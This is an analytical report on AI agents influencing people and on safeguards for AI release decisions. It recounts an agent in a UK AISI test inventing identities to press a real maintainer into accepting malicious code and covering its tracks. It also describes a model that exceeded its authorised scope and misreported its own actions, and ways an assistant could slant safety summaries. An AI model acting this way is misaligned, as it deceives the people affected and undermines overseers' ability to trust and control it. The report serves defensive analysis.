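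In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The five other models took none in a combined 44 runs.

The figure of 9 in 43 isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that Mythos 5 will behave like this in any one run, because some runs influenced others. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The conditions were also unusual, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

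In the most serious run, the agent tried to get harmful code into an open-source project unrelated to the test. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a real maintainer to accept the code.

*AI Agent Lied To A Student*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, describes the exchange from the student's side. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, was looking for projects to improve his portfolio when he noticed the harmful code and posted a warning. The agent replied from the account that had proposed the change and said the code was harmless. It then used a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany, to support its own claim and urge the maintainer to accept the change.

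Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He checked with Claude, made by the same company as Mythos 5, and stood by his warning. The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons".

The invented engineer was a well-chosen trick because a careful maintainer should want an independent opinion. Suppose that after Demir's warning the maintainer thought there was an 80% chance that the code was harmful, or odds of 4 to 1. If engineers who don't know the author vouch for harmless code four times as often as for harmful code, one such endorsement should lower the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. An endorsement from the author's second account should leave them at 4 to 1. A maintainer who believed the engineer existed could have reasoned correctly and still approved the code.

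This was deceptive persuasion rather than coercion, because the agent tried to change what the maintainer believed about the code and attached no penalty to a refusal. After Demir's public challenge, the agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. In related attempts, it sent people messages and files to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. Someone who relies on such a tool can therefore become a target without reading the message.

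AISI found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance had made the difference.

### Why the agent turned to people

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI's explanation is that it was working on a hard task and kept looking for ways to complete it. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had also led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the rules. Anthropic had deliberately created a similar situation for Alex, in which no honest option seemed to be available.

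The resemblance weakens the objection that such scenarios are too contrived to matter, because configuration errors are common and one was enough to produce the same kind of dead end. But the dead end doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior. AISI reports that in some runs they behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

Whether the agent knew that its targets were real is harder to settle. In August, AISI called the evidence mixed. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the further analyses that AISI and Anthropic each published on 23 October. Mythos 5 continued its attack even after it had been told that the targets were real. It may not have believed this, but a system that continues after such a warning is unsafe either way.

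Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment". In an earlier post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it had blamed this incident and others from its own testing partly on poor operational security and partly on its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions.

Constantin reports Anthropic's finding that newer models began the same attack far less often when the company replayed the episode. That is encouraging, but newer models may behave well in a replay only because they are better at recognising a test, a weakness that the blackmail study revealed. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, and AISI plans an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

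### How much the agents needed to know

Alex's threat depended on a secret that it had only because the company had given an email agent access to everyone's messages. Taking away that access would have removed the threat. MJ Rathbun needed only a public record and a guess about Shambaugh's motives. The agent in AISI's test researched the maintainers, but its main trick would have worked on almost any of them, because maintainers generally trust a second opinion from someone with no stake in the change.

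Keeping private information away from agents therefore protects a decision-maker against blackmail much better than against an invented colleague. It protects public figures less, because so much about them is already on record and some people compile files on politicians that an agent could use instead of searching for the information itself.

Both real maintainers refused, which is reassuring, but two refusals are a small sample, and incidents in which a maintainer was fooled are less likely to come to light. Both men also had some advantages. Shambaugh could point to a written policy, so he didn't have to judge the agent's argument on the spot. The maintainer in AISI's case had help from Demir, a stranger who happened to be looking at the project in the last week of July.

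## The GoLaxy files on American lawmakers

GoLaxy is a Beijing company that analyses online opinion for Chinese businesses and government bodies. In August 2025, two researchers at Vanderbilt University, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, revealed that they had nearly 400 pages of its internal documents. These describe a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, for studying individuals online and influencing them through fake accounts. In one document, the company claims to have built profiles of 117 members of Congress.

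Nobody has measured whether the system changed a lawmaker's mind. The documents mainly show what GoLaxy wanted to build and sell, with some evidence of what it already had.

### A leak that outsiders could not verify

According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, a colleague sent Goldstein a link to a set of PDFs in Chinese in April 2025, and he pasted parts of them into a language model to see what they were. Benson, who speaks Mandarin, was sceptical at first. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that the leaker appears to have been an employee unhappy with pay and working conditions. Most of the documents are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

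*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, published that August, notes that Axios could not independently verify the documents, which were not yet public. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) released them on 8 September. Goldstein and Benson, in *The GoLaxy Documents*, present the archive as a way for policymakers and journalists to examine the evidence directly. Reading the documents doesn't settle whether the company did what it claimed.

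Some evidence from outside the leak supports the documents. Former US officials told the Times that American spy agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's work for Chinese intelligence and security agencies. In *Outsourcing Influence*, a report for the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, Ohlberg (2026) notes that GoLaxy had publicly listed security and military bodies among its clients. GoLaxy removed references to its national security work from its website after the Times contacted it. That fits with the documents being genuine, though a company facing bad publicity might do the same even if they were fake.

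GoLaxy called the Times's information "misinformation". It denied building a bot network or doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections, and said it was independent of any government agency. It also said that its products mainly used open-source data, "without specially collecting data targeting U.S. officials". This last denial could be true even if the company had the 117 profiles, because a company that collects posts from prominent people in many countries will have American lawmakers' posts without singling them out.

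GoLaxy's independence is also in dispute. The state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company, and current and former US officials told the Times they had little doubt that the Chinese government endorsed its influence work. But Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the government controls it directly.

### What the Smart Propaganda System was said to do

The fullest description comes from two scripts for a demonstration to leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They probably date from 2020, since they refer to Hong Kong's national security law of that year as recent. In the scripts, GoLaxy says the system would first collect news, posts and messages from 8 million sources, covering places including Hong Kong, Taiwan, the United States and India. Each day, software would sort this material into political events and identify the views of people and outlets.

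The system would then pick out the people behind an event. In the scripts' example, the team was monitoring 9.66 million Twitter users and 180,000 Hong Kong users. It looked for people arguing about the security law and a possible trip to Taiwan by Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state. It identified more than 3,000 leading participants, over 100 opinion leaders and more than 20 news outlets. The team claims to have profiled such people's behaviour, active hours, political leanings and opinions.

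The next task was to write rebuttals. The system would look for false claims and gaps in logic in what critics of China had written, and for disagreements among the critics. For instance, the team used Elon Musk's remarks about China's handling of Covid to rebut Western criticism. The system's writing tools could continue a draft, suggest source material, write a long article, or reword one article into several versions.

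To deliver the messages, the team had built up several hundred humanlike accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram, and could make them post, comment and repost from a single control panel. Slides on managing these accounts describe an invented person behind each one, with a nationality, language, time zone, interests, social role and political leaning that the account's activity is supposed to match.

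The documents are vaguest about how the system adjusted to responses. One script lists evaluation and feedback among the technical problems the system solves, but doesn't explain how it measures a response. A strategy paper in the archive proposes a loop in which the system chooses targets, finds their weak points, sends messages and assesses the effect. Benson told The Record that the personas' adaptability struck him most, but neither script gives an example of a persona changing its approach after a reply.

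Both scripts were also requests for support. The team tells its superiors that parts of the system were already in use at the Ministry of State Security, a military intelligence bureau and the State Council's office for Hong Kong and Macao. But it also says it has taken only the first step of a long march, with no national project or funding behind it. In its plan for 2021, the group expected to identify its core users only in 2022 and 2023, and it assigned one person to growing fake accounts. The team's claims are compatible if the agencies were using the monitoring tools while the personas were still experimental.

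### How personal the tailoring was

In Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025), Goldstein describes an ability to tailor messages "down to the individual" and says nobody had done this before. The archive contains much stronger evidence that GoLaxy was profiling individuals than that it was writing messages tailored to them.

One design document lists what a profile of a social media user would contain, including the person's real name, sex, birthday, email address, location, follower counts, posting counts and favourite topics. Another note reports progress on Hong Kong, where the team wanted profiles of 200,000 of an estimated 750,000 Twitter users, with their age, occupation and education. By then the team had collected 32.1 million Twitter accounts and 245.8 million posts, or fewer than eight posts per account. That is far too little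 to infer most people's personalities, and such inferences are unreliable for a single named person even with much more data.

A requirements document from March 2024 describes a newer product for analysing intelligence, with richer profiles of prominent people. It specifies 19 components for each person, including career, family tree, social connections, statements and their tone, and the hours when the person is online. The basic facts would come from Wikidata, a free public database. The document also includes a template for following an American presidential election, which would mark in red any part of a candidate's programme that concerned China. The document gives instructions to programmers, so it doesn't show that the product worked. Its sections on analysing connections between people list the requirements as still undecided.

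A record of what a senator has said about tariffs, and to whom, would probably help a persuader more than a personality score, which is not among the 19 components.

The tools for writing and posting seem designed for mass posting, which doesn't need a file on each reader. Rewording one article several times lets many accounts push the same argument without looking identical, but it doesn't tailor the argument to anyone. The posting rules, dated November 2020, allow several accounts to publish the same message at once and stop any one account from repeating it within four hours. The Times found it unclear whether GoLaxy had used GoPro to generate and send targeted propaganda automatically.

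Other parts of the archive go much further, but they are proposals. One is a plan to feed false data to recommendation algorithms so that chosen content appears in particular users' feeds. The strategy paper proposes analysing people's psychological weaknesses, and it credits Cambridge Analytica, the British firm known for political targeting on Facebook, with helping Donald Trump win in 2016. The experiments on personality matching give little reason to think such methods could have so large an effect, and a research team asking for money has an incentive to believe they can.

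The files may also understate what the company can do now. Axios and The Record both connect the personas with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of language models, but most of the dated documents predate DeepSeek's well-known reasoning model of January 2025. The Times reports only that GoLaxy's public platform had begun to use DeepSeek, according to its website. GoLaxy's 2020 writing tools would have been much weaker than any current model, and the older documents don't show how well a newer version writes for one reader.

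### Were all 117 lawmakers Republicans?

News outlets describe the 117 lawmakers differently. The Record writes of "at least 117 Republican members of Congress". DiMolfetta, in *Researchers detail new 'gray zone conflict' in AI-driven Chinese propaganda*, calls them sitting lawmakers. The Times, which reviewed the documents, says GoLaxy claimed to have profiles of 117 "current and former" members.

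According to the Times, every representative listed in the documents that Vanderbilt obtained was a Republican, including Byron Donalds, Chip Roy and Andy Biggs, but GoLaxy probably collected information on Democrats too. The Record's Republican label is therefore fair for the names in the leak, but it doesn't establish that the company followed only one party. Not all 117 people were sitting members of Congress.

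The list may omit Democrats because it came from a project on the American right. The documents also mention 4,000 right-wing influencers and supporters of Trump. GoLaxy claimed to track more than 2,000 other American political and public figures, as well as journalists, scholars and entrepreneurs.

According to the Times, the documents don't show how detailed the information in the lawmakers' profiles was or what GoLaxy did with it. A profile could contain anything from a name and a photograph to all 19 components. It could also consist of an official biography and a voting record, which embassies, lobbyists and newspapers all keep.

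Tracking powerful people also has uses other than persuasion. In a request in the archive, a customer asks GoLaxy to monitor senior officials, party leaders, army chiefs and religious leaders in countries from Pakistan to Angola, to get warning of coups, unrest and policy changes that could affect Chinese investments. A file on a member of Congress might similarly be meant to predict a vote, although it would also help someone trying to change that vote.

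### Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United States

The evidence that GoLaxy acted on its research is strongest for Hong Kong. The Times reports that the company identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts during the dispute over the security law, then spread messages that played down public opposition. In the team's script, 180,000 is the number of Hong Kong users it monitored, and it singled out the 3,000 leading participants. The team claims in the script that the system could answer such people quickly, but gives no count of messages sent or opinions changed.

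During the pandemic, the company used fake Facebook accounts to spread Musk's praise of China's Covid policies, according to the documents. The effort doesn't seem to have made much difference, since public opposition eventually forced the government to abandon the policy.

Other slides set out a plan for Hong Kong's legislative elections. The team would build up a batch of accounts and post calm, reasonable-sounding replies under posts by Beijing's critics, to divide the critics. People would write the replies with help from algorithms. The slides also list the team's problems, including a lack of special data and of customers with a real use for the system.

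The archive includes a report on online opinion in Taiwan in the last week of November 2023, six weeks before the presidential election. GoLaxy counted 634,448 posts and reactions and analysed how each party was doing. It advised "our side" to mobilise an online army against the ruling Democratic Progressive Party's claim that its main rival would sell Taiwan out. The report is good evidence that GoLaxy recommended an influence campaign, but much weaker evidence that anyone carried one out. The recommended arguments were aimed at voters, not at any particular official. The ruling party kept the presidency but came out weaker, and the Times found that experts disagreed about whether the effort had any effect.

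No one has shown that GoLaxy ran a campaign in the United States or that any of its personas wrote to a member of Congress. Former officials told the Times that American spy agencies had watched for a campaign and seen none.

A message from an invented voter would probably reach a staff member or a chatbot before it reached a lawmaker, if it ever did. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that congressional offices now use chatbots to sort constituents' mail, prepare questions for hearings and write speeches. A profile of a lawmaker might be more useful for choosing a topic than for wording each message. If it showed that a congresswoman worried about electricity bills in her district, a few hundred invented constituents could send generic complaints about them, and her office's software might report a surge of concern.

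### What researchers added in 2026

Ohlberg's April 2026 report describes GoLaxy as part of a large industry. Chinese officials can damage their careers by letting online anger escalate, and since 2016 a central directive has required government units at every level to respond promptly to such anger. Universities, courts, hospitals and tax offices therefore pay companies to monitor what people write about them. Many of these companies also sell tools for managing paid or volunteer commenters, and some now work on foreign platforms.

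She found that people still run most of these systems with the help of software, and that fully automatic ones seem to be largely in testing. Drawing partly on an analysis by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, she reports that GoLaxy was short of money and had trouble creating fake people on Facebook. The fake accounts named in its files were at an early stage and didn't appear to be running sophisticated campaigns.

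Western platforms had also slowed the work by looking for accounts that act together. GoLaxy made its personas harder to detect by giving each one its own device, a stable internet address and a fixed time zone, but this took more effort per persona. The extra effort matters less for reaching 117 lawmakers than for reaching a million voters, so the platforms' defences probably protect the public better than they protect officials. Generative AI has made the writing easier, so companies need fewer staff who write good English.

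One of GoLaxy's competitors may be a greater concern. Ohlberg names Beijing TRS Information Technology, which lists the Ministry of State Security among its customers and specialises in predicting election results. None of its internal documents have leaked, so it is unknown whether it keeps similar files on foreign politicians.

*China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) examines a leak from another Chinese company, Geedge Networks, which makes internet censorship equipment. The leaked documents describe combining a person's internet traffic, location and social connections into one profile. This information is much more intimate than what GoLaxy could get from public posts, and would be more useful to a persuader. But Geedge wanted the profiles to predict which citizens might cause trouble, and a shortage of advanced chips seems to have slowed the work. The company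 has exported its systems to countries including Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Benson and Goldstein fear that Chinese equipment abroad could give hidden access to the data it collects, though they say the documents don't show this happening.

Other China-linked groups have tried to influence American debates. EdexLive's *China using ChatGPT to target US AI debate* summarises a June 2026 report by OpenAI, which had banned two sets of ChatGPT accounts probably run from China. One set produced comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices, and the other attacked American tariffs. EdexLive's account does not connect either set with GoLaxy. Both targeted the general public, and OpenAI found that they attracted "no authentic engagement".

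### A fake Marco Rubio

In June 2025, someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. According to a State Department cable from early July, the impostor used the messaging app Signal to contact three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, and left voice messages for at least two of them. The department believed the impostor wanted to get information or access to accounts. Officials said the attempts were unsuccessful.

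The impostor targeted powerful people by impersonating Rubio. This required recordings of him, which are easy to find, and a way to contact people he might plausibly call. Nothing in the cable suggests that the impostor knew what any of the five targets cared about. There was little need to, because a foreign minister will take a message from the US secretary of state seriously whatever it says. Confirming the caller's identity defeats this trick but doesn't protect against a tailored message from someone using their real identity.

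GoLaxy's personas would also use false identities, but those of ordinary people. A foreign minister has no reason to listen to an unknown member of the public, so such a persona would have to persuade through what it wrote. Someone could combine the two methods by having a fake Rubio mention a worry that the minister had raised in a speech. A file like GoLaxy's would help the impersonator find that worry, though nobody has reported an attempt that used such a file.

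### Caucus Pulse

A program for studying lawmakers, called Caucus Pulse, came to light in Congress in November 2026. According to Truthout, which cites The Washington Sun, a staff member of Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, built it with Claude. It tracked the public statements of House Democrats and the party's factions so that Jeffries could improve his messages. The staffer had bought tens of thousands of the lawmakers' posts from X, formerly Twitter. The Washington Sun found the source code in a public repository.

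Jeffries's office didn't deny that the program existed. A spokesperson said that a staff member had run a short experiment "in a personal capacity", without official resources, and that Jeffries had not known about it. The program's description of its user as a research analyst in the Democratic leader's research and writing shop is in some tension with this account. But the main facts are better established than those about GoLaxy, which denies most of the claims in the leaked documents.

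Caucus Pulse and GoLaxy both collected politicians' public posts and sorted them by opinion. Even 20,000 posts divided among about 215 House Democrats would average more than 90 each, compared with 7.6 per account in GoLaxy's note on Twitter users.

The important difference is that a message from a GoLaxy persona would have hidden who wrote it and why. A party leader is supposed to know what his members think and to try to persuade them. Anything the program helped to write would have come from Jeffries in his own name, and a member who disliked it could have told him so.

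A sender who acts openly can still manipulate people, for example by playing on some members' fear of losing their seats. But Truthout's account describes only tracking and a plan for better messages. It doesn't show that anyone used the program to write to a particular member, or that any vote changed.

GoLaxy's script describes a team of about 50 people, including seven senior researchers. Their system also included fake accounts and covered several countries, but one congressional staffer can now build, as an experiment, the part that collects politicians' statements and works out where each of them stands.

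## Protecting a safety decision from targeted influence

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Nobody has reported that an AI system tried to influence that decision. Developers rarely explain such decisions in public, and tracing this one from test results to sign-off shows where an AI system could influence the people involved and what might protect them.

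### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company held the model back because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model also showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception.

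Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* summarises the Wall Street Journal's original report on the tests. The model sometimes continued without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it also did worse than its predecessor in two unnamed safety evaluations.

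Jain said the model had improved on "laziness", a tendency to slacken on difficult tasks, and described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. Someone therefore had to weigh an improvement customers would notice against a fault many of them might not. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to go ahead. Its annual developer conference was the next day, and Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic's models.

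Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had explained the opposite decision, to release the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several weeks of delays while OpenAI strengthened its safeguards until it judged them sufficient. Much of the evidence there also concerned staying within scope. In one evaluation, researchers gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

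A result of zero attempts should be reported with the number of tests. At 95% confidence, no attempts in 20 tests would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, and no attempts in 300 with a rate of up to about 1%. If an assistant shortened the result to "no attempts", the summary would be accurate, but an executive could not tell how reassured to be.

### From test results to sign-off

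CBS News attributes the GPT-6.1 Astra decision to OpenAI without naming the person or committee who made it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the normal procedure for severe risks, but OpenAI was already revising it by the time of the decision, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Under the 2025 version, a new frontier model goes through automated tests, and staff compare the results with levels they set in advance. They compile the results and any "noteworthy observations" into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff. The panel can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached a dangerous capability, or ask for further evaluation, such as testing by human experts.

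Staff also write a Safeguards Report for a model that has reached a capability threshold. It describes how severe harm could happen, how well each protection works and how much risk remains. The panel then recommends release, asks for more tests, or says what would have to change. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

A board committee oversees this process. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told Fortune (2025) that the committee can request delays until the company has taken certain precautions, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release. OpenAI says company leadership briefs the committee on the safety tests for major releases. The committee therefore relies partly on a summary from the people whose decision it is checking.

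An AI assistant could help with the writing at every stage. The table shows what it might produce and whose judgement that could affect.

| Stage | What an AI system could write or advise | Whom it could influence |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Code that scores the runs, and labels for which runs count as failures | Engineers who accept the scores |
| Capabilities Report | A draft, including which observations are noteworthy | Its human authors, then the whole panel |
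| Safeguards Report | Arguments about how much risk remains | Safety staff and the panel |
| Panel review | Private summaries and answers to questions | Each member separately |
| Final decision | A one-page briefing | A few executives |
| Board oversight | Slides for the leadership's presentation | The committee's members |

Slanted work at the testing stage would reach everyone, because all the later documents depend on the test scores, but it would be hard to tailor to particular readers. The final briefing would be easier to tailor, because it has few readers and there is plenty of information about each of them.

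GPT-6.1 Astra's reported faults would be especially harmful in an assistant that helps with this work. A new model that misreports what it has done might also misreport its own tests if its developer let it write them up.

Under the framework, the panel makes a "holistic judgment" about the evidence and is meant to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. Both rules are sensible, since tests can be flawed and needless delays should be avoided. But an assistant that favoured a launch could also use either rule to argue for it without saying anything false.

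### How developers assess this risk themselves

Developers' own assessments give little attention to influence over the people who make safety decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It sets out three levels of severity for each except manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. Its examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and campaigns to sway public opinion.

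OpenAI thinks that monitoring a model after release may be a better answer to manipulation than testing it beforehand. That's reasonable for campaigns aimed at the public, which only become possible at scale once people can use the model. But monitoring after release can't protect the decision about whether to release the model, because that decision has already been made.

The framework's section on loss of control comes closer to covering targeted influence. A model at the middle level could insert subtle flaws into its work that survive expert review, and could exploit gaps in monitoring. A slanted safety summary would be this sort of flaw, though the framework's examples concern software and long projects.

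Other developers' published risk reports generally treat influence over decisions as a kind of sabotage, as Google DeepMind does with its category of "decision sabotage". These reports assess whether a model has aims that would lead it to slant its work for the company or a government customer, and whether it could do so unnoticed. They can then conclude that the risk is low because the model shows no sign of hidden aims. The absence of such signs is little evidence that a model won't slant its advice because a user told it to, or because it has learned to please. It also doesn't measure how much the model's briefings influence their readers.

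### One record that everyone reads

Researchers have at least some evidence from AI experiments about recording views early, withholding profiles, warning people and changing how AI presents its advice. Most of the other safeguards come from fields such as auditing, medicine and banking, where people designed them to counter human error and human influence.

One borrowed safeguard is a shared record. Everyone who has a say reads the same document, with links to the raw logs, so an AI system can't stress different facts to different readers. With GPT-6.1 Astra, an AI system could have written private summaries telling a product manager that the model was less lazy and a safety manager that it exceeded its authority. Both summaries would have been true, but a shared record would have shown both managers the trade-off.

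OpenAI's 2025 framework already includes part of this. The company documents the reports sent to the panel, along with the panel's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary.

The evidence that a shared record would weaken AI influence is indirect. In Hackenburg and Margetts's trial, messages tailored to the wrong person persuaded less than general ones, so a text tailored to one reader should work less well on the others. But the general messages also persuaded people, so although a shared record prevents tailoring, one slanted document can still mislead a whole committee.

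An assistant can also leave out the same fact for everybody, as both summaries did in the invented example of the two launch readers. A fixed template helps prevent this, for example by requiring the number of runs and the failure rate under each test condition. Whoever writes the template then decides what to include, instead of the assistant, and does so before knowing the results.

Busy people will probably ask an assistant to summarise the long record, which brings back the private summaries. A company could allow this if each summary goes into the record, where colleagues can read it.

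### Criteria written before the results arrive

Clinical researchers often state in advance what result would count as success, because it's easy to find a reason to like a result after seeing it. OpenAI's framework likewise sets thresholds for its automated tests in advance. An AI system arguing for a launch then has to argue against a threshold that people chose when they had no launch to defend.

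The threshold in Anthropic's trial seems to have helped the analysts resist their agent in this way, but the trial can't confirm this because every group had one.

Treating unclear cases as dangerous adds protection. OpenAI says it has treated models as having reached a dangerous level of capability when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. Under such a rule, an assistant can't get a model released just by casting doubt on a worrying result, because doubt is a reason for caution.

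Criteria still need interpreting, and an assistant could influence how a decision-maker interprets them. In February 2026, safety experts said OpenAI had failed to apply safeguards that its own framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when the risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown. If an executive asked an assistant which interpretation was correct, it might give her the one that suited her, along with good reasons for it. A company could reduce this risk by asking someone who hasn't seen the results to interpret the wording.

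Test conditions matter as much as the threshold. OpenAI said in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra that "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", according to Fortune (2026). Two Stanford researchers told the magazine that the model's technical documentation didn't always properly explain how the company had run the tests.

Reporting the best score is cautious when a test measures a dangerous ability, because an attacker will look for the settings that work best. When a test measures a safety property, such as staying within scope, the best score makes the model look safer than it is. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing a safety test by luck. If staff try five settings and report the best result, the chance of a pass rises to about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), assuming the results are independent. The criteria should therefore fix the settings and the number of runs as well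 as the score threshold.

People can also change the criteria for a safety decision. OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the highest level of capability, so the rewrite in August 2026 is not suspicious. But whoever drafts new criteria while a powerful model awaits release is also a decision-maker, and probably drafts with AI help. Keeping the old version beside the new one would at least let others see which changes made the pending release easier.

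Fixed criteria can be wrong. A badly designed test may block a safe model or pass an unsafe one, and the people who notice need a way to say so. They could overrule the test, which OpenAI's holistic judgement allows, as long as they put a written reason in the shared record.

### Views written down before the advice

Each reviewer can read the test record and write down which way she leans and why before opening any AI advice. Forecasting panels use a similar routine so that members don't copy the most confident member.

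The experiments suggest that stating a preference first gives modest protection. Analysts in Anthropic's trial who did so still often gave up their preference. They also chose whether to state one, and people with firm views may be harder to move, which could explain some of the apparent protection. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, all the participants who chatted with an AI had already said which way they were leaning, and the chat still shifted their choices.

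Writing a view down may be more useful for detecting influence. Suppose four of six reviewers change from "delay" to "release" after reading the same AI summary. Without a record of their earlier views, the chair sees six people in favour of release. With one, she can ask the four what changed their minds and check whether it's in the logs. The summary may have pointed out something real, so a change of mind justifies checking but not discounting the vote.

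The record should start with the analysis that precedes the release decision. If an analyst consults an agent before deciding how to weight the test runs, its advice may shape the weighting enough to settle that decision. She can write down her intended method in a few minutes before consulting the agent, and can still change it later if she says why.

This safeguard can make people stubborn. Someone who has committed to a view may defend it against good advice, particularly if her boss has read it. A company could collect everyone's first views privately before revealing them together.

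### A second system from another developer

When a model has summarized logs for a reviewer, the reviewer can give the raw logs to a model from a different company and ask for its own summary, without showing it the first one. If the first model slanted its summary because of how its developer trained it, the other model may not share the slant.

The best example so far of a second AI system helping happened by accident. The student Sinan Can Demir checked his warning about harmful code with Claude, which was made by the same company as the model that was deceiving him. So even a related model can help if it has no part in the plan. But this one case doesn't show how often a second system would catch a subtle omission.

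Two models are also less independent than two strangers, because developers train them on much of the same text. Suppose each misses a certain omission 30% of the time. Both would miss it 9% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but 19.5% of the time if the mistakes had a correlation of 0.5 (0.3² + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7). The second model would still help, but it would catch only about a third of the first model's misses instead of more than two-thirds.

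Both models also read the same logs. An agent that knew an AI system would summarise its runs could leave text in the logs to mislead that system. Agents in the UK test that spread to the internet in July tried to mislead people's AI coding tools in much the same way.

When the two accounts differ, the reader may accept the one she likes. The disagreement is useful only if it leads someone to check the logs. Secrecy is also a problem, since OpenAI would hardly want to send test results for an unreleased model to Anthropic or Google. It could instead run an openly available model on its own computers, though that model might be weaker.

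### Keeping the reader's profile from the model

An assistant can't use information about decision-makers that it doesn't have, so a company could have it write safety summaries in a fresh session, with no stored memory and no access to email or calendars. The request could be for a document for "the release panel", without naming anyone on it.

Withholding a decision-maker's profile from the model is one of the better-tested safeguards, because several experiments have compared models with and without a profile, though mostly on members of the public or invented people. It seems to protect only slightly against ordinary persuasion, since profiles added little in the largest political trials. It seems to protect more against inappropriate agreement, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues found more often when a model had a profile of the user, and more still against blackmail, which depends on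 private information.

Even without a profile, a reader's question can show which answer she wants. The company could have the panel agree beforehand on neutrally worded questions, so that the model receives the same request whoever is asking. Withholding names helps less with prominent executives, because a model may have learned about them in training and could infer who is on the panel.

These protections also remove some useful help. A director with no technical background gets the same text as an engineer, and an assistant without memory can't point out that a similar fault caused trouble last year. Readers can recover some of this help by saying what they need, for example by asking for an explanation of confidence intervals. The request reveals a gap in the reader's knowledge, but that is much less useful to a manipulator than a record of the times she signed too quickly.

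### Checking who is speaking

In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra invented people and used them to deceive developers. Jackson quotes the institute's finding that the model also posted comments from fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. A release review is vulnerable to the same tactic if anyone with an account can comment in the documents and chat threads where it takes place. An engineer who vouches for a fix or an outside expert who calls a failure harmless might not exist.

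Bank staff who receive a request to move money call the customer back on a number already on file, never on one given in the request. A release review could use the same remedy. Someone would phone the engineer or ask her in person to confirm her comment, at least when it could change the result. The attempt to impersonate Marco Rubio in 2025 shows why a familiar voice isn't enough to confirm who is speaking.

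Such a call establishes that a person exists and sent the message, but not that she wrote or checked it. If an assistant drafted her comment and she approved it without much thought, the call will confirm that a real engineer endorses the argument, even though she hardly knows it. The caller therefore has to ask what she tested. That takes perhaps ten minutes for each important comment, which is practical for a release but would be too slow for routine software changes. Open-source projects often can't do this at all, because they accept work from strangers.

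### Evaluators from outside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having third-party evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. OpenAI's earlier rules were looser, with the 2025 framework promising independent testing "when available and feasible" and the 2026 document saying only that the company may seek outside experts' views.

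Evaluators with direct access can run their own tests and read the logs, so a slanted summary written for the company's executives influences them less. They also have no launch date to meet, which protects the decision against optimism from any source, including the company's own staff.

GPT-6 Astra is an example of what outside evaluation can add. OpenAI called it the company's most aligned model to date and found it far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the same model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. These findings could both be right, because OpenAI's tests included explicit restrictions and a lure inside a hacking benchmark, while the institute's concerned attacks on software that other projects depend on. Someone who read only OpenAI's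 results would have had a much more favourable view of how the model handles limits.

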